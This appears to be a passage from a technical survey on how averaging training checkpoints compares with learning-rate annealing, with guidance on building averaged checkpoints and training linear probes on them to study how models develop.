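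Their largest reported gains are those of merged checkpoints over raw ones. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, merging raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 31.1 to 36.6 (about 9 more problems solved) and a 100-billion-parameter model's from 54.3 to 61.6 (about 12 more). Annealing might have raised the scores by less, the same amount or more.

Tian and colleagues compared merging with annealing and found that merging did better. They continued training a 16.3-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, in two branches on 400 billion tokens of higher-quality data. In one branch, they lowered the learning rate along the one-minus-square-root curve. In the other, they kept it constant and averaged the checkpoints, saved every 25 billion tokens, with equal weights.

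Across all benchmarks, the annealed model averaged 62.67 and the merged one 63.95. The merged model scored higher in all five categories, by 0.7 (code) to 2.6 points (professional knowledge). The gains reached 2.7 points on MATH, 2.4 on HumanEval and 2.1 on MMLU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge. The abstract gives larger percentages, which are probably relative improvements like those in the paper's tables. After both models had the same fine-tuning, the merged one still scored higher, 64.07 to 62.90.

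Tian and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best average score on each side. They also tried several window lengths for merging, which gave it more chances to score high by luck. This selection could explain part of the 1.3-point lead, but probably not why the lead appears in every category.

They also tested merging earlier in the same kind of run. At 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, they ran real decays of 100 billion tokens and compared each with the mean of four checkpoints spanning the same length. The merged models closely followed the annealed ones at all five stages, with a smaller advantage than in the main experiment. This test is more relevant to studying a model's development because it covers most of a training run and involves no switch to better data.

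### Tracking a 25-trillion-token run

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 120-billion-parameter model, describes merging checkpoints as a routine way to monitor training. After warmup, the learning rate stayed at 0.00045 until 20 trillion tokens into the run, then fell to a hundredth of that over the last 5 trillion.

NVIDIA saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens. At each evaluation, it built three merged models by averaging the checkpoints from the last 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens, weighting them to imitate a one-minus-square-root learning-rate decay. It scored the merged models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. During the stable phase, the best of the three beat the raw checkpoint by 2 to 4 points on average.

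This figure has two limits as a measure of recovery. It compares merged models with raw checkpoints, as the HumanEval results above do. It also slightly favours merging, because it compares the best of three merges with a single raw score. If chance moved each merged model's score by about half a point, the highest of the three would tend to be a lucky one. But the gain is consistent over trillions of tokens, which suggests that luck explains only a small part of it.

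Once the learning rate began to fall, the raw checkpoints caught up with the merged ones, and by the end of training the two curves largely coincided, as one would expect if merging and annealing remove much the same noise. NVIDIA still found merging useful at that point, and the base model it passed on to the next stage of development was a merge over 500 billion tokens.

NVIDIA compared merging directly with annealing on a smaller architecture with 30 billion parameters. Merges that imitated a decay of about 500 billion tokens did better than checkpoints from a real decay, as Tian and colleagues had also found. Merges that imitated decays of 1 trillion and 1.5 trillion tokens did no better than real decays. NVIDIA concludes that merging works best as a substitute for short decays. But it tried only one weighting curve and one checkpoint spacing, and it leaves open whether others would do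 better over long windows.

The report also estimates how much training is saved by not running cooldown branches. Two branches of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion add up to 4 trillion, or 16% of the 25 trillion tokens in the main run. Merging removes the need to train these branches for evaluation, but it did not reduce the compute used in the main run, since NVIDIA kept the 5-trillion-token decay.

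### Averaging and annealing together in an image generator

Hu and colleagues report all the numbers needed for a full comparison. At five points in the training of their image generator, they evaluated the raw weights, an EMA of the constant-rate run, a model annealed over the previous 40,000 steps, and an EMA of that annealed run. The table gives FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones; lower is better. The last column is the improvement from the constant-rate EMA divided by the improvement from annealing alone.

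| Training steps | Raw | EMA only | Annealing only | Annealing and EMA | Share of annealing's gain recovered by EMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 13.73 | 9.50 | 9.71 | 9.36 | 105% |
| 340,000 | 13.82 | 9.42 | 9.52 | 9.23 | 102% |
| 360,000 | 11.58 | 9.27 | 9.61 | 9.32 | 117% |
| 380,000 | 11.08 | 9.23 | 9.57 | 9.18 | 122% |
| 400,000 | 11.15 | 9.21 | 9.49 | 9.12 | 117% |

The EMA did better than annealing alone at every point, and it recovered between 96% and 102% of the improvement from combining the two. These percentages depend heavily on the raw scores, which are erratic. The raw FID fell by 2.2 between 340,000 and 360,000 steps, while the EMA's fell by only 0.15.

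Combining annealing with an EMA gave a better FID than either alone at 400,000 steps and at most of the other points. Adding an EMA to the annealed run improved FID at all five points, by 0.29 to 0.39. Adding annealing to the EMA improved it at four points, by 0.05 to 0.19, and made it slightly worse at 360,000 steps.

The evidence for this second step is weaker than the FID scores suggest. Hu and colleagues also report the Inception Score, which rewards images that are both recognisable and varied, and sFID, a version of FID that is more sensitive to layout. On both measures, the EMA without annealing did better than the EMA with annealing at all five points, so whether annealing adds anything to an EMA depends on the measure used.

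### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the length of the decay that averaging has to replace. Tian and colleagues used averaging to imitate decays of up to 400 billion tokens late in a run of more than 10 trillion tokens, when the model was changing slowly. In the AlgoPerf experiments, averaging had to replace a cosine schedule that falls over nearly the whole run. An averaging window long enough to match that schedule would include checkpoints from a period of rapid learning, when averaging is a poor substitute for annealing. NVIDIA's results on the smaller architecture fit this explanation, since merging lost its advantage between 500 billion and 1 trillion tokens.

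The measured gap also depends on how the constant-rate runs were tuned. The AlgoPerf study generally kept optimiser settings that earlier work had tuned for a decaying learning rate, which may have put its constant-rate runs at a disadvantage. Meterez and colleagues tuned the two kinds of run separately and found almost no gap. The gain from annealing also depends on batch size. When they trained the smaller model with batches 16 times larger, the constant rate with averaging generally beat cosine decay at all but the shortest training length. Larger batches leave less noise for annealing to remove, while a high learning rate still brings faster progress.

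Averaging can even do harm when the raw weights have already been annealed. In *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) trained a 286-million-parameter language model for 3,000 steps and averaged its last eight checkpoints, which covered 7.5% of the run. They repeated each experiment with five data orderings and measured the loss in bits per byte.

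In one version of the run, the learning rate fell to 5% of its peak and stayed there. The equal average was then 0.0007 worse than the final checkpoint, while a mixture of 60% final checkpoint and 40% average was 0.0008 better. Ousherovitch and Wang's explanation is that a nearly complete cooldown leaves little noise to cancel, so the equal average loses more by moving the weights back towards earlier values than it gains.

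Another run stopped the learning rate decay at 15% of the peak. Compared with the more annealed run, the loss of the final checkpoint rose by 0.0038, while the loss of a mixture of 45% final checkpoint and 55% checkpoint average fell by 0.0008. Whether the change in schedule looks harmful or helpful therefore depends on which weights are evaluated. This mixture also beat the final checkpoint of the more annealed run by about 0.0016. In a larger model, combining the higher final rate with averaging again gave a lower loss than the standard recipe in all three repetitions.

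These differences are tiny, but they affect how to interpret a comparison. Averaging looks most valuable when compared with a raw checkpoint at the full learning rate. It can look useless or harmful when compared with one that has nearly finished annealing, which is consistent with the first result.

Training data can also distort the comparison. NVIDIA's run switched to better data at 20 trillion tokens, exactly when the learning rate began to decay, and OpenCoder's annealing branch also changed both together. Averaging stable-phase checkpoints can reduce their noise, but it cannot add what the model would have learned from the later data. Comparing such an average with the released model may therefore understate how well averaging imitates annealing.

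Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both branches the same new data, and merging had its largest advantage in that comparison. One possible reason is that the constant-rate branch kept taking full-sized steps on the better data, while the decaying branch took smaller and smaller ones. If so, part of merging's lead came from learning more from the new data rather than from removing noise.

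Finally, the choice of metric can reverse the result. In the same work, the merged model did better on benchmarks, but the annealed model had a lower language-modelling loss (0.675, compared with 0.697). Tian and colleagues see this as a sign that the merged model generalises better. A simpler possible explanation is that the loss depends on the probability the model gives to every token, whereas a benchmark score changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. A model can therefore assign slightly worse probabilities throughout a text and still answer more questions correctly.

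### What "much of the benefit" means in numbers

Only the image generator gives the share recovered directly, but rough estimates are possible for two of the language-model studies.

In another test, Tian and colleagues report an average benchmark score of 60.33 for a single unmerged checkpoint. Annealing scored 2.3 points above that and merging 3.6, so merging recovered about 155% of annealing's benefit. The exact percentage is unreliable because the three scores come from different selections of checkpoints, but the comparison suggests that both methods improve the model by more than the difference between them.

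We don't know how much annealing would have lowered the loss in Meterez and colleagues' experiments. According to Liu and colleagues' formula for GPT-2 small, a model of similar size, finishing at the full learning rate raises the loss by about 0.066. If annealing lowered the loss by that much here, the largest gap of 0.0051 would mean that averaging recovered about 92% of the benefit. The two studies used different learning rates and data, so this figure is only a rough guide.

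By these estimates, averaging recovers at least 90% of the gain from a short decay, and on some measures it exceeds that gain. No comparable figure is available for long decays, where averaging did less well in the AlgoPerf experiments and in NVIDIA's longer merges.

None of these percentages applies to decodability. If a probe is already almost perfect on raw checkpoints, as most were on OpenCoder, there is almost no benefit to recover, so the percentage is meaningless. For a harder property, annealing might raise the probe's score by several points. An average that matches the annealed model's loss could recover all of that gain or hardly any, because the two models can still differ internally. Measuring this would require training the same kind of probe on raw, averaged and annealed checkpoints from one run.

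## Choosing and building the average

A developer can keep an exponential moving average (EMA) of a model's weights during training, while a researcher studying a finished model has to average whatever checkpoints the developers saved. In both cases, a longer average removes more noise but reflects an older network. Most choices about how to build the average trade noise against lag, which is the mean age of the weights in the average.

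### During training or afterwards

Keeping an EMA requires access to the training loop and memory for a second copy of the weights. In *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024), Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx updated their EMA every 16 steps and found no difference from updating it at every step. They also kept five EMAs with different values of β, the fraction of the old average that survives each update, so they could compare five window lengths in a single training run. They report that a copy of an image classifier with 24 million parameters takes about 90 MB. At the same four bytes per parameter, each EMA of a model with 7 billion parameters takes 28 GB. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* kept its averages in the computer's main memory to free GPU memory.

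The developer has to choose β, the decay coefficient of an exponential moving average, before the run starts. As Tian and colleagues point out, this means the average can imitate only one learning-rate decay. A window average needs only the saved checkpoints, so a researcher can try different windows and averaging coefficients after training has ended. However, the checkpoints take up storage, and the average leaves out the steps between them. For example, five checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart contain only five of the 4,001 sets of weights that the run passed through.

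Public checkpoints can be much further apart than that. Wang and colleagues used two public models trained at a constant learning rate, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and the 9-billion-parameter OpenEuroLLM Prelude. Their SmolLM3 checkpoints are about 100 billion tokens, or 40,000 steps, apart, and their Prelude checkpoints about 40 billion tokens, or 2,400 steps. An EMA over every step can't be recovered from these checkpoints, because the weights from the steps in between are missing.

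### Reconstructing other EMAs after training

Developers who save running averages of the weights during training can choose the averaging length later. In *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2023) stored these averages at intervals, then combined them into averages of other lengths.

The simplest case uses one ordinary EMA. Let x be the raw weights and y their EMA, stored at step t and again Δ steps earlier. Subtracting a scaled copy of the older average from the newer one cancels everything before the last Δ steps:

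yₜ − β^Δ·yₜ₋Δ = (1 − β)(xₜ + βxₜ₋₁ + … + β^(Δ−1)·xₜ₋Δ₊₁)

With β = 0.999 and snapshots 1,000 steps apart, β^Δ is about 0.37. Subtracting 0.37 times the older snapshot from the newer one and dividing by 0.63 gives an average over just the last 1,000 steps. Adding these averages in different proportions approximates a longer or shorter EMA.

Karras and colleagues used a different kind of average, in which the weights from step τ count in proportion to τ^γ, so the random starting weights count for nothing and the averaged stretch grows in proportion to the length of training. They kept two of these averages, with γ = 16.97 and γ = 6.94, and saved both every 4,096 steps. To build a new average, they chose how much each training step should count and used least squares to find the closest combination of stored averages. With a few dozen snapshots, the match is almost perfect. Storing only one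 average per snapshot also works, but much less accurately. The method let them make plots in a month of GPU time that would otherwise have taken a thousand GPU-years.

### Window, spacing and weights

*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* measured how the averaging window affects the number of steps a model needs to reach a target score. A window of about 1% of the training run consistently worked well, and a broad range of windows was effective on each task. These runs used a cosine schedule and were judged on how quickly they reached the target, so 1% is only a starting point for a run with a constant learning rate.

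Public checkpoints can be too far apart to fill even this modest window. At the end of the SmolLM3 series, 1% of the run is 42,000 steps and includes two checkpoints. For Prelude, 1% is about 9,500 steps, just short of the 9,600 that five checkpoints span.

Tian and colleagues averaged a constant-rate run and found that longer windows generally gave better benchmark scores, although the gains shrank as the window grew. They conclude that the length of the window matters more than the number of checkpoints in it or their spacing. To test spacing separately, they fixed the window at 80 billion tokens and filled it with different numbers of checkpoints:

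| Checkpoints averaged | Spacing in billions of tokens | All benchmarks | Without language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 60.33 | 58.96 |
| 2 | 40 | 62.77 | 60.21 |
| 4 | 20 | 63.36 | 61.04 |
| 8 | 10 | 63.78 | 61.34 |
| 16 | 5 | 63.63 | 61.26 |

The last column is the plain mean of the other four benchmark categories. It leaves out language modelling because that score jumps from 64.98 for one checkpoint to 79.83 for two, while the merged model in the main comparison scored only 68.67. The single checkpoint may therefore have been evaluated on a different set of tests. In this column, averaging two checkpoints gives about half of the largest gain, averaging four gives almost 90%, and going from eight to sixteen adds nothing.

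Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, also averaged only a few checkpoints, using the latest four to monitor small language models during training on long texts. They tested this on one model size with 25 combinations of training lengths. The average closely matched separate models trained with a linear decay, while the raw checkpoints were worse and more erratic. In the longest combination, the four checkpoints spanned about 1.5 billion tokens, or 1.2% of the model's total training.

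*MaP* (2025), a paper on evaluating models during training, reports that merging four to eight checkpoints saved 12.5 billion tokens apart makes evaluation curves much steadier. But it measures steadiness by the rank correlation between score and training step, which is highest when the score never falls. This measure would count a real decline as instability, so it should not guide the choice of averaging window in a study of rise-and-fall patterns.

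Developers who average at the end of training often use much shorter windows. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model released as a merge of its last six checkpoints. The checkpoints were 25 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, apart, so the window covered about 8 billion tokens, or 0.1% of pre-training. The learning rate had already fallen to a tenth of its peak. *Puro-2B* (2026) also averages six late checkpoints, over 469 steps and about 3 billion tokens. Windows this short may be enough at the end of training, when the learning rate is low, but they are a poor guide for the stable phase, where there is much more noise to remove.

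The weighting of the checkpoints matters less than their number, at least over short windows. In Tian and colleagues' main experiment, equal weights scored 63.95 and weights imitating a one-minus-square-root decay scored 64.06, a difference that could easily be chance. An EMA over the same kind of checkpoints scored 63.01. Over short windows, Wang and colleagues found small, mixed differences between ordinary weights and their corrected weights, with a median gap of about 0.35 points. Over long windows, the corrected weights, which concentrate on the middle of the window, usually did better.

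Averaging improves a model less when the run has already annealed, however the average is built. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares 22 merges with the checkpoint its developers had selected, and no merge beat that checkpoint on every measure. The best merges came from the final annealing stage. An equal average of 13 checkpoints ranked first overall, nearly tied with an average weighted towards the latest checkpoints.

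A study of how a model develops during training also needs to use the same averaging rule throughout. NVIDIA reported the best of three windows at each evaluation of *Nemotron 3 Super*, which is sensible for monitoring quality. But in a series of probe results, switching windows between checkpoints would change both the noise and the lag, and could itself produce a bump.

### Calculating the lag

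For K equally weighted checkpoints saved s steps apart, the ages are 0, s, 2s and so on up to (K − 1)s. Their mean is

lag = s(K − 1)/2

In an EMA updated at every step, weights that are m steps old have the share (1 − β)βᵐ. Multiplying each age by its share and adding up gives

lag = β/(1 − β) steps

An EMA with β = 0.999 lags by 999 steps. If the developer updates it only every 16 steps, the same β gives a lag 16 times as long.

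For unequal shares, the lag is the sum of each share times its checkpoint's age. Calculating it also helps check that the shares are in the right order. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* states that its one-minus-square-root weights favour the most recent checkpoints. Under Tian and colleagues' theorem, however, these weights give the oldest of six checkpoints a share of 0.41 and the newest 0.09, so the lag is 3.4 intervals, or 5.5 billion tokens. Reversing the shares would reduce it to 1.6 intervals, or 2.5 billion tokens. SK Telecom may have used a different formula or only described it loosely, but it is worth printing the shares before merging if copying the recipe.

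The table is for a hypothetical run of 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. It shows what an equally weighted average would give if the noise were independent across checkpoints.

| Checkpoints K | Window in steps | Lag in steps | Noise variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 5 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 9 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 11% |
| 20 | 19,000 | 9,500 | 5% |

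The 1% rule would give two checkpoints, which leave half the variance. Averaging five leaves 20% and adds 1,500 steps of lag, while averaging nine leaves 11% and adds another 2,000. Five is a reasonable choice unless the researcher expects the property to appear and disappear within a few thousand steps, because the average could then flatten a real peak. On a graph, the result belongs at the middle of its window, since the average of the checkpoints from 46,000 to 50,000 steps, for example, describes the network around step 48,000.

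A researcher with only these files could also take an EMA over the checkpoints. Setting β to (K − 1)/(K + 1) gives the same lag as an equal average of K checkpoints and, when the noise is independent, leaves the same 1/K of the variance. For K = 5, β is 2/3. An EMA never fully drops old checkpoints, and with this β, 13% of its weight falls on checkpoints outside the five-checkpoint window. The equal average is easier to interpret because every reading has a definite start and end.

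An EMA updated at every step is better than either. With β = 0.9995, its lag is 1,999 steps, almost the same as that of a five-checkpoint average. In the quadratic model of a noisy weight, averaging five checkpoints leaves about 20% of the variance in a steep direction, where the weight returns to its best value within about 10 steps. The EMA leaves about 0.5%, because it averages thousands of points instead of five. In a flatter direction, where the return takes about 1,000 steps, the five-checkpoint average leaves 36% and the EMA leaves 33%. Much of the EMA's advantage is therefore in the steep directions, and saving checkpoints more often within the same window recovers some of it.

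### Fixed and proportional windows

A fixed window covers the same number of steps throughout the run, while a proportional window, like those of Karras and colleagues, covers the same fraction of the training so far. Their averages lag by t/(γ + 2) steps at step t. With γ = 6.94, the lag is about 11% of elapsed training, or about 1,100 steps at step 10,000 and 11,000 at step 100,000.

Letting the window grow during training makes sense because networks change fastest early on. The networks in a 4,000-step average differ much more at step 5,000 than at step 80,000. Karras and colleagues found that the best averaging length grew slightly faster than the length of the run. They also found preliminary evidence that the best average was shorter at higher learning rates.

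A growing window, though, brings back the problem that averaging was meant to solve if the aim is to compare early and late decodability. Suppose the window is 5% of elapsed training and the checkpoints are again 1,000 steps apart. Averaging leaves half the noise variance at step 20,000, when the window holds two checkpoints, and a fifth at step 80,000, when it holds five. If noise lowers decodability, the probe's score would rise between these steps even if the network had learned nothing, and the same effect could hide a real fall.

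A fixed window removes a similar share of the noise at each point, provided the learning rate is constant. It is the safer choice within the stable phase, once the window is a small part of the training so far. A 4,000-step window covers 5% of the training so far at step 80,000, but 80% at step 5,000, where the average is little use for studying any particular moment.

If the developers saved checkpoints more often early in training, the researcher can average a fixed number of checkpoints and let their spacing grow. Averaging five checkpoints cancels independent noise equally well whether they are 250 steps apart early on or 1,000 steps apart later. In the flatter directions, however, the average removes less noise early on, because checkpoints 250 steps apart are not independent in those directions. When a result depends on comparing the first part of training with the rest, running the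 analysis with both kinds of window shows whether the choice matters.

### Noise removed against lag added

Ousherovitch and Wang give the clearest account of this trade-off. Their method, Terminal Shrinkage Averaging, mixes the final checkpoint with an equal average of the last K checkpoints:

result = (1 − α) × final checkpoint + α × average

At α = 0 the result is the raw final checkpoint, and at α = 1 it is the full average. Assuming that the loss is quadratic near the end of training, they derive the expected excess loss R for any mix:

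R(α) = R(0) − α(N − L) + ½α²C

N measures the noise that a small amount of averaging removes, and L measures the progress lost by moving towards older weights. C is the expected squared distance between the final checkpoint and the average, with steep directions counting more. A little averaging helps if N is larger than L. Because the last term grows with the square of α, each further step towards the average helps less and eventually does harm. The best mix is α = (N − L)/C, or the nearest value between 0 and 1 if that falls outside the range.

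The run that annealed to 5% of the peak learning rate fits this formula. Its eight checkpoints were 32 steps apart, and the best mixture tested, α = 0.40, beat the final checkpoint by 0.0008 bits per byte. Putting this gain and the full average's shortfall of 0.0007 into the formula gives an improvement of about 0.0038α − 0.0045α², which peaks at α = 0.42. The improvement turns negative above α = 0.84, which is why the full average (α = 1) did worse than the final checkpoint. Quadratic curves fitted to all the mixtures tested matched the measured gains almost perfectly.

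Because the average already includes the final checkpoint, a mix with α = 0.40 gives that checkpoint a share of 0.65 and each of the other seven 0.05. The mix lags by 45 steps, compared with 112 for the full average. But if the noise is independent across checkpoints, 44% of the variance remains, compared with 12.5% for the full average. A developer who wants the lowest loss may therefore prefer the mix, while a researcher who wants comparable probe results may accept the full average's slightly higher loss to reduce noise.

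The best mix also depends on how far the run has annealed. The best α was 0.55 when the learning rate stopped falling at 10% of its peak, and 0.70 when it stopped at 15%. This trend suggests that an equal average is close to best at the full learning rate of a stable phase, although Ousherovitch and Wang did not test that. It may also explain why favouring recent checkpoints helped in their experiments but not in Tian and colleagues'. In runs that stopped at 10%, an equal average lowered the loss by 0.0007, exponential weights by 0.0019 and the mix with α = 0.55 by 0.0021.

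An overlong window did much more damage than a poor choice of α. In the same runs, an equal average of 16 checkpoints spaced 64 steps apart, which covered about a third of training, was 0.0052 worse than the final checkpoint. The mix with α = 0.55 improved on the final checkpoint for all nine combinations of K and spacing tested. A partial mix is therefore a useful safeguard for a researcher who has to average near the end of an annealed run.

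The best amount of averaging can also differ between parts of a network. In further runs, Ousherovitch and Wang's best rule used α = 0.65 for the matrices inside the network and did not average the input embeddings, which turn each token into numbers. This improved on a single α by only about 0.00015, which is too small a gain to justify probing a network whose parts come from different stretches of training.

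### Building the averaged checkpoint

The averaging program can load one checkpoint at a time, multiply its weights by that checkpoint's share of the average and add them to a running total, so it never needs to hold all K checkpoints in memory. The checkpoints must come from the same run or a direct continuation of it, with the same architecture, tokenizer and arrangement of weights. The program can leave out the optimiser state, which is needed to resume training but not to probe the model. *Puro-2B* averages only the model's parameters.

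The running total needs high precision. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If an EMA with β = 0.999 is at 0.02 and the current weight is 0.03, the update should add 0.00001, but the result rounds back to the old value and the EMA doesn't move. Wang and colleagues added up their checkpoints in 32-bit precision and converted only the result to bfloat16. Ousherovitch and Wang stored checkpoints in bfloat16 but built and evaluated the averages in 32-bit precision. For probing, the raw and averaged networks should run in the same format so that rounding doesn't add a difference between them.

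Networks with batch normalisation need their normalisation statistics recomputed after the weights are averaged. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, rescales each activation using a stored mean and variance, and these no longer fit once the weights have changed. For example, suppose an activation is w times an input with variance 1, and w is 1.4 at one checkpoint and 0.6 at another. The stored variances are 1.96 and 0.36, which average 1.16, but the averaged weight of 1 gives a variance of 1. When Morales-Brotons and colleagues averaged these statistics along with the weights of an image classifier, EMAs with long windows failed outright. Recomputing the statistics by running the training data through the averaged network restored full performance. Models without batch normalisation, including standard Transformers, don't need this step.

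Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. SK Telecom averaged the router's weights with the other weights and found this better than excluding them. Leaving them out would pair a router from one moment with experts averaged over a longer period. Tian and colleagues checked how evenly a merged model used its experts. On average, the busiest expert in a layer received 55% more tokens than an equal share, and the least used received 20% fewer. In the annealed model, the figures were 60% and 32%. Merging therefore did not disrupt the routing in that model, but any new average is worth checking the same way, because a token that goes to a different expert produces different activations for the probe.

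### Checking the loss before probing

A probe can return a score even when the averaged network is damaged, so the researcher should first measure that network's loss on held-out text, along with the loss of each checkpoint in the average. In the stable phase, the average should normally have a lower loss than the checkpoints in it. A loss above the newest checkpoint's suggests that the window is too long, the shares are in the wrong order or the normalisation statistics are out of date. To test the program, the researcher can give one checkpoint a share of 1 and the others 0, which should reproduce that checkpoint's loss exactly.

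It also helps to read some of the averaged network's output. When Wang and colleagues merged 40 Prelude checkpoints covering 1.56 trillion tokens with the ordinary weights, the merged models no longer generated and ended their answers normally. They scored 33 to 36 points lower on grade-school mathematics problems than merges of the same checkpoints with the corrected weights. But the faulty merges scored slightly higher in seven of the 18 task-group comparisons, all in knowledge, reading or semantics, so those scores alone would not have revealed the fault.

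Repeating the loss comparison at several points in training shows whether averaging lowers the loss by a similar amount each time, relative to the raw checkpoints. If averaging helps much more at some points than at others, a change in the probe's score between them may partly reflect that difference.

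## Training and reading probes on an averaged network

Once an averaged checkpoint passes the loss check, a researcher can probe it like any other network. To compare readings from different stages of training, she has to keep everything except the weights the same, including the sentences and the probe's settings.

### The procedure

Suppose the researcher who wants to tell *walk* from *walked* has chosen a window of five checkpoints. She first fixes the sentences, their division into training, validation and test sets, the layer, and the probe's penalty on large coefficients. She also checks that the five files differ, because if two are identical, one point in training makes up 40% of the average. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, excluded one Pythia model because its public checkpoints included duplicate weights.

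For each window, she averages the weights, runs all the sentences through the resulting network and saves its activations. She does the same with the raw checkpoint in the middle of the window. This checkpoint has the same age as the averaged network, so lag doesn't distort the comparison.

She then standardises the activations of each network separately, subtracting each activation's mean over the training sentences and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a network with activations half as large would need coefficients twice as large to make the same predictions. A penalty on squared coefficients would then be four times as high, so the probe could do worse just because the activations were smaller.

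*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how language models retrieve items from their context, standardises activations in this way and fits eight probes, each with 1,000 new training prompts and 1,000 new test prompts. It reports the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. Each probe needs new data because logistic regression with a squared penalty has a single best solution, so changing only the random seed would give the same probe. The eight draws should be the same for every network, so that an unusually easy draw raises the raw and averaged scores together and largely cancels in the difference.

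A probe result from one division of the data can be quite misleading. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 200 pairs of sentences in which one or two mild words change the moral meaning, such as lying to *protect* or to *humiliate* someone. Accuracy first reached 0.70 at 4,000 steps with two of four divisions of the same pairs, and at 7,000 steps with the other two. Repeating the probe on different divisions doesn't show whether another training run of the model would follow the same path. Testing that requires several runs of the same model, such as those in *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty runs.

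The choice of layer can also change the trend. In Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the accuracy gap between the best layer and the final layer grew throughout training, reaching 0.317. Picking the best layer separately at each checkpoint also favors scores that are high by chance, especially where scores are noisier. It is safer to choose one layer on the validation set and use it at every checkpoint, or to report every layer.

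### Control labels and untrained networks

The random-label test that Li and Subramani used comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They found that linear probes predicted parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks but were more selective. The random labels should stay the same across checkpoints, and the control probe should use the same data and penalty as the real one.

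A good control tests for the shortcut that a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin is 0.284, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect score.

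Accuracy on random labels can depend on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gave each distinct word a random part of speech, and its prompt-based probe still learned 74.48% of these labels. Such labels are easier to learn from a network that represents word identity clearly. If averaging makes word identity clearer, accuracy on random labels could rise. Selectivity, the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on random ones, could then fall even if the network represents the property as well as before. Both accuracies are therefore worth reporting along with selectivity.

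An untrained network, ideally the step 0 checkpoint from the same run, gives a second baseline. It goes through the same procedure but is left out of every average. On an easier set of 240 sentence pairs, such as *betrayed the woman* and *greeted the woman*, Reblitz-Richardson's probes had a mean accuracy of 0.586 on an untrained OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters. A classifier whose only input was which words each sentence contained reached 0.86. The trained model's score of about 0.95 is therefore weaker evidence about the model than a comparison with chance would suggest.

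### Why each network needs its own probe

Training one probe on a raw checkpoint and applying it to all the averaged ones tests whether the property still lies in the same direction, and on the same scale, as in the original network. If that direction has rotated, the old probe can fail where one trained on the averaged network would succeed.

Ravulapalli and Chadha compared fixed and retrained probes on a 7-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning on code. The probes had to recover which task a prompt had assigned to a given name. The score of a probe trained on the base model and kept unchanged fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training, while the score of probes retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Even this smaller fall is uncertain, because they also report an analysis of the same training branch in which a retrained probe showed no detectable trend.

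Reusing a probe unchanged is the right test for someone who wants to keep the same monitor after a model update. Using that probe to measure decodability would put the averaged network at a disadvantage, because the probe has adapted to the peculiarities of one raw checkpoint, including its noise.

### What the activations of an averaged network are

Averaging weights doesn't automatically average activations. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. If a unit receives 0.4 in one network and −0.2 in another, its outputs are 0.4 and 0, which average to 0.2. But a unit that receives the average input, 0.1, outputs 0.1.

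In practice the two can be very close. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied pairs of networks that are linearly connected, meaning that every mixture of their weights along the straight line between them is about as accurate as the networks themselves. They found that these pairs also have a property they call layerwise linear feature connectivity. If f(θ) stands for the activations at some layer of a network with weights θ, the property is

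c · f(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) = αf(θ_A) + (1 − α)f(θ_B)

for every layer and every α between 0 and 1, where c is a positive number. With α = 0.5, the averaged network's activations point in the same direction as the average of the two networks' activations, though their length may differ.

Zhou and colleagues made linearly connected pairs by training a network briefly, copying it, and training the copies separately with the data in different orders. They also used independently trained networks after reordering the neurons of one to match the other. For each test image, they measured the cosine similarity between the two sides of the equation, which is 1 when the directions are identical. It was close to 1 in almost all layers at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The original networks' activations were clearly less similar to each other, so the two sides didn't match merely because the networks were alike.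 The factor c was usually close to 1.

The matrix multiplications inside a network help explain this result. Suppose the two networks multiply activations H_A and H_B by weights W_A and W_B, and the averaged network already has the average activations at this point. The average of the two products then exceeds the averaged network's product by

¼(W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B)

Zhou and colleagues found that this term was very small in linearly connected networks. For example, if weights of 1.0 and 1.1 multiply activations of 2.0 and 2.2, the products average 2.21, and the averaged network gives 1.05 × 2.1 = 2.205. The gap depends on the difference in weights times the difference in activations, so it shrinks quickly as the networks get closer together. This is a reason to expect a good match between neighbouring checkpoints.

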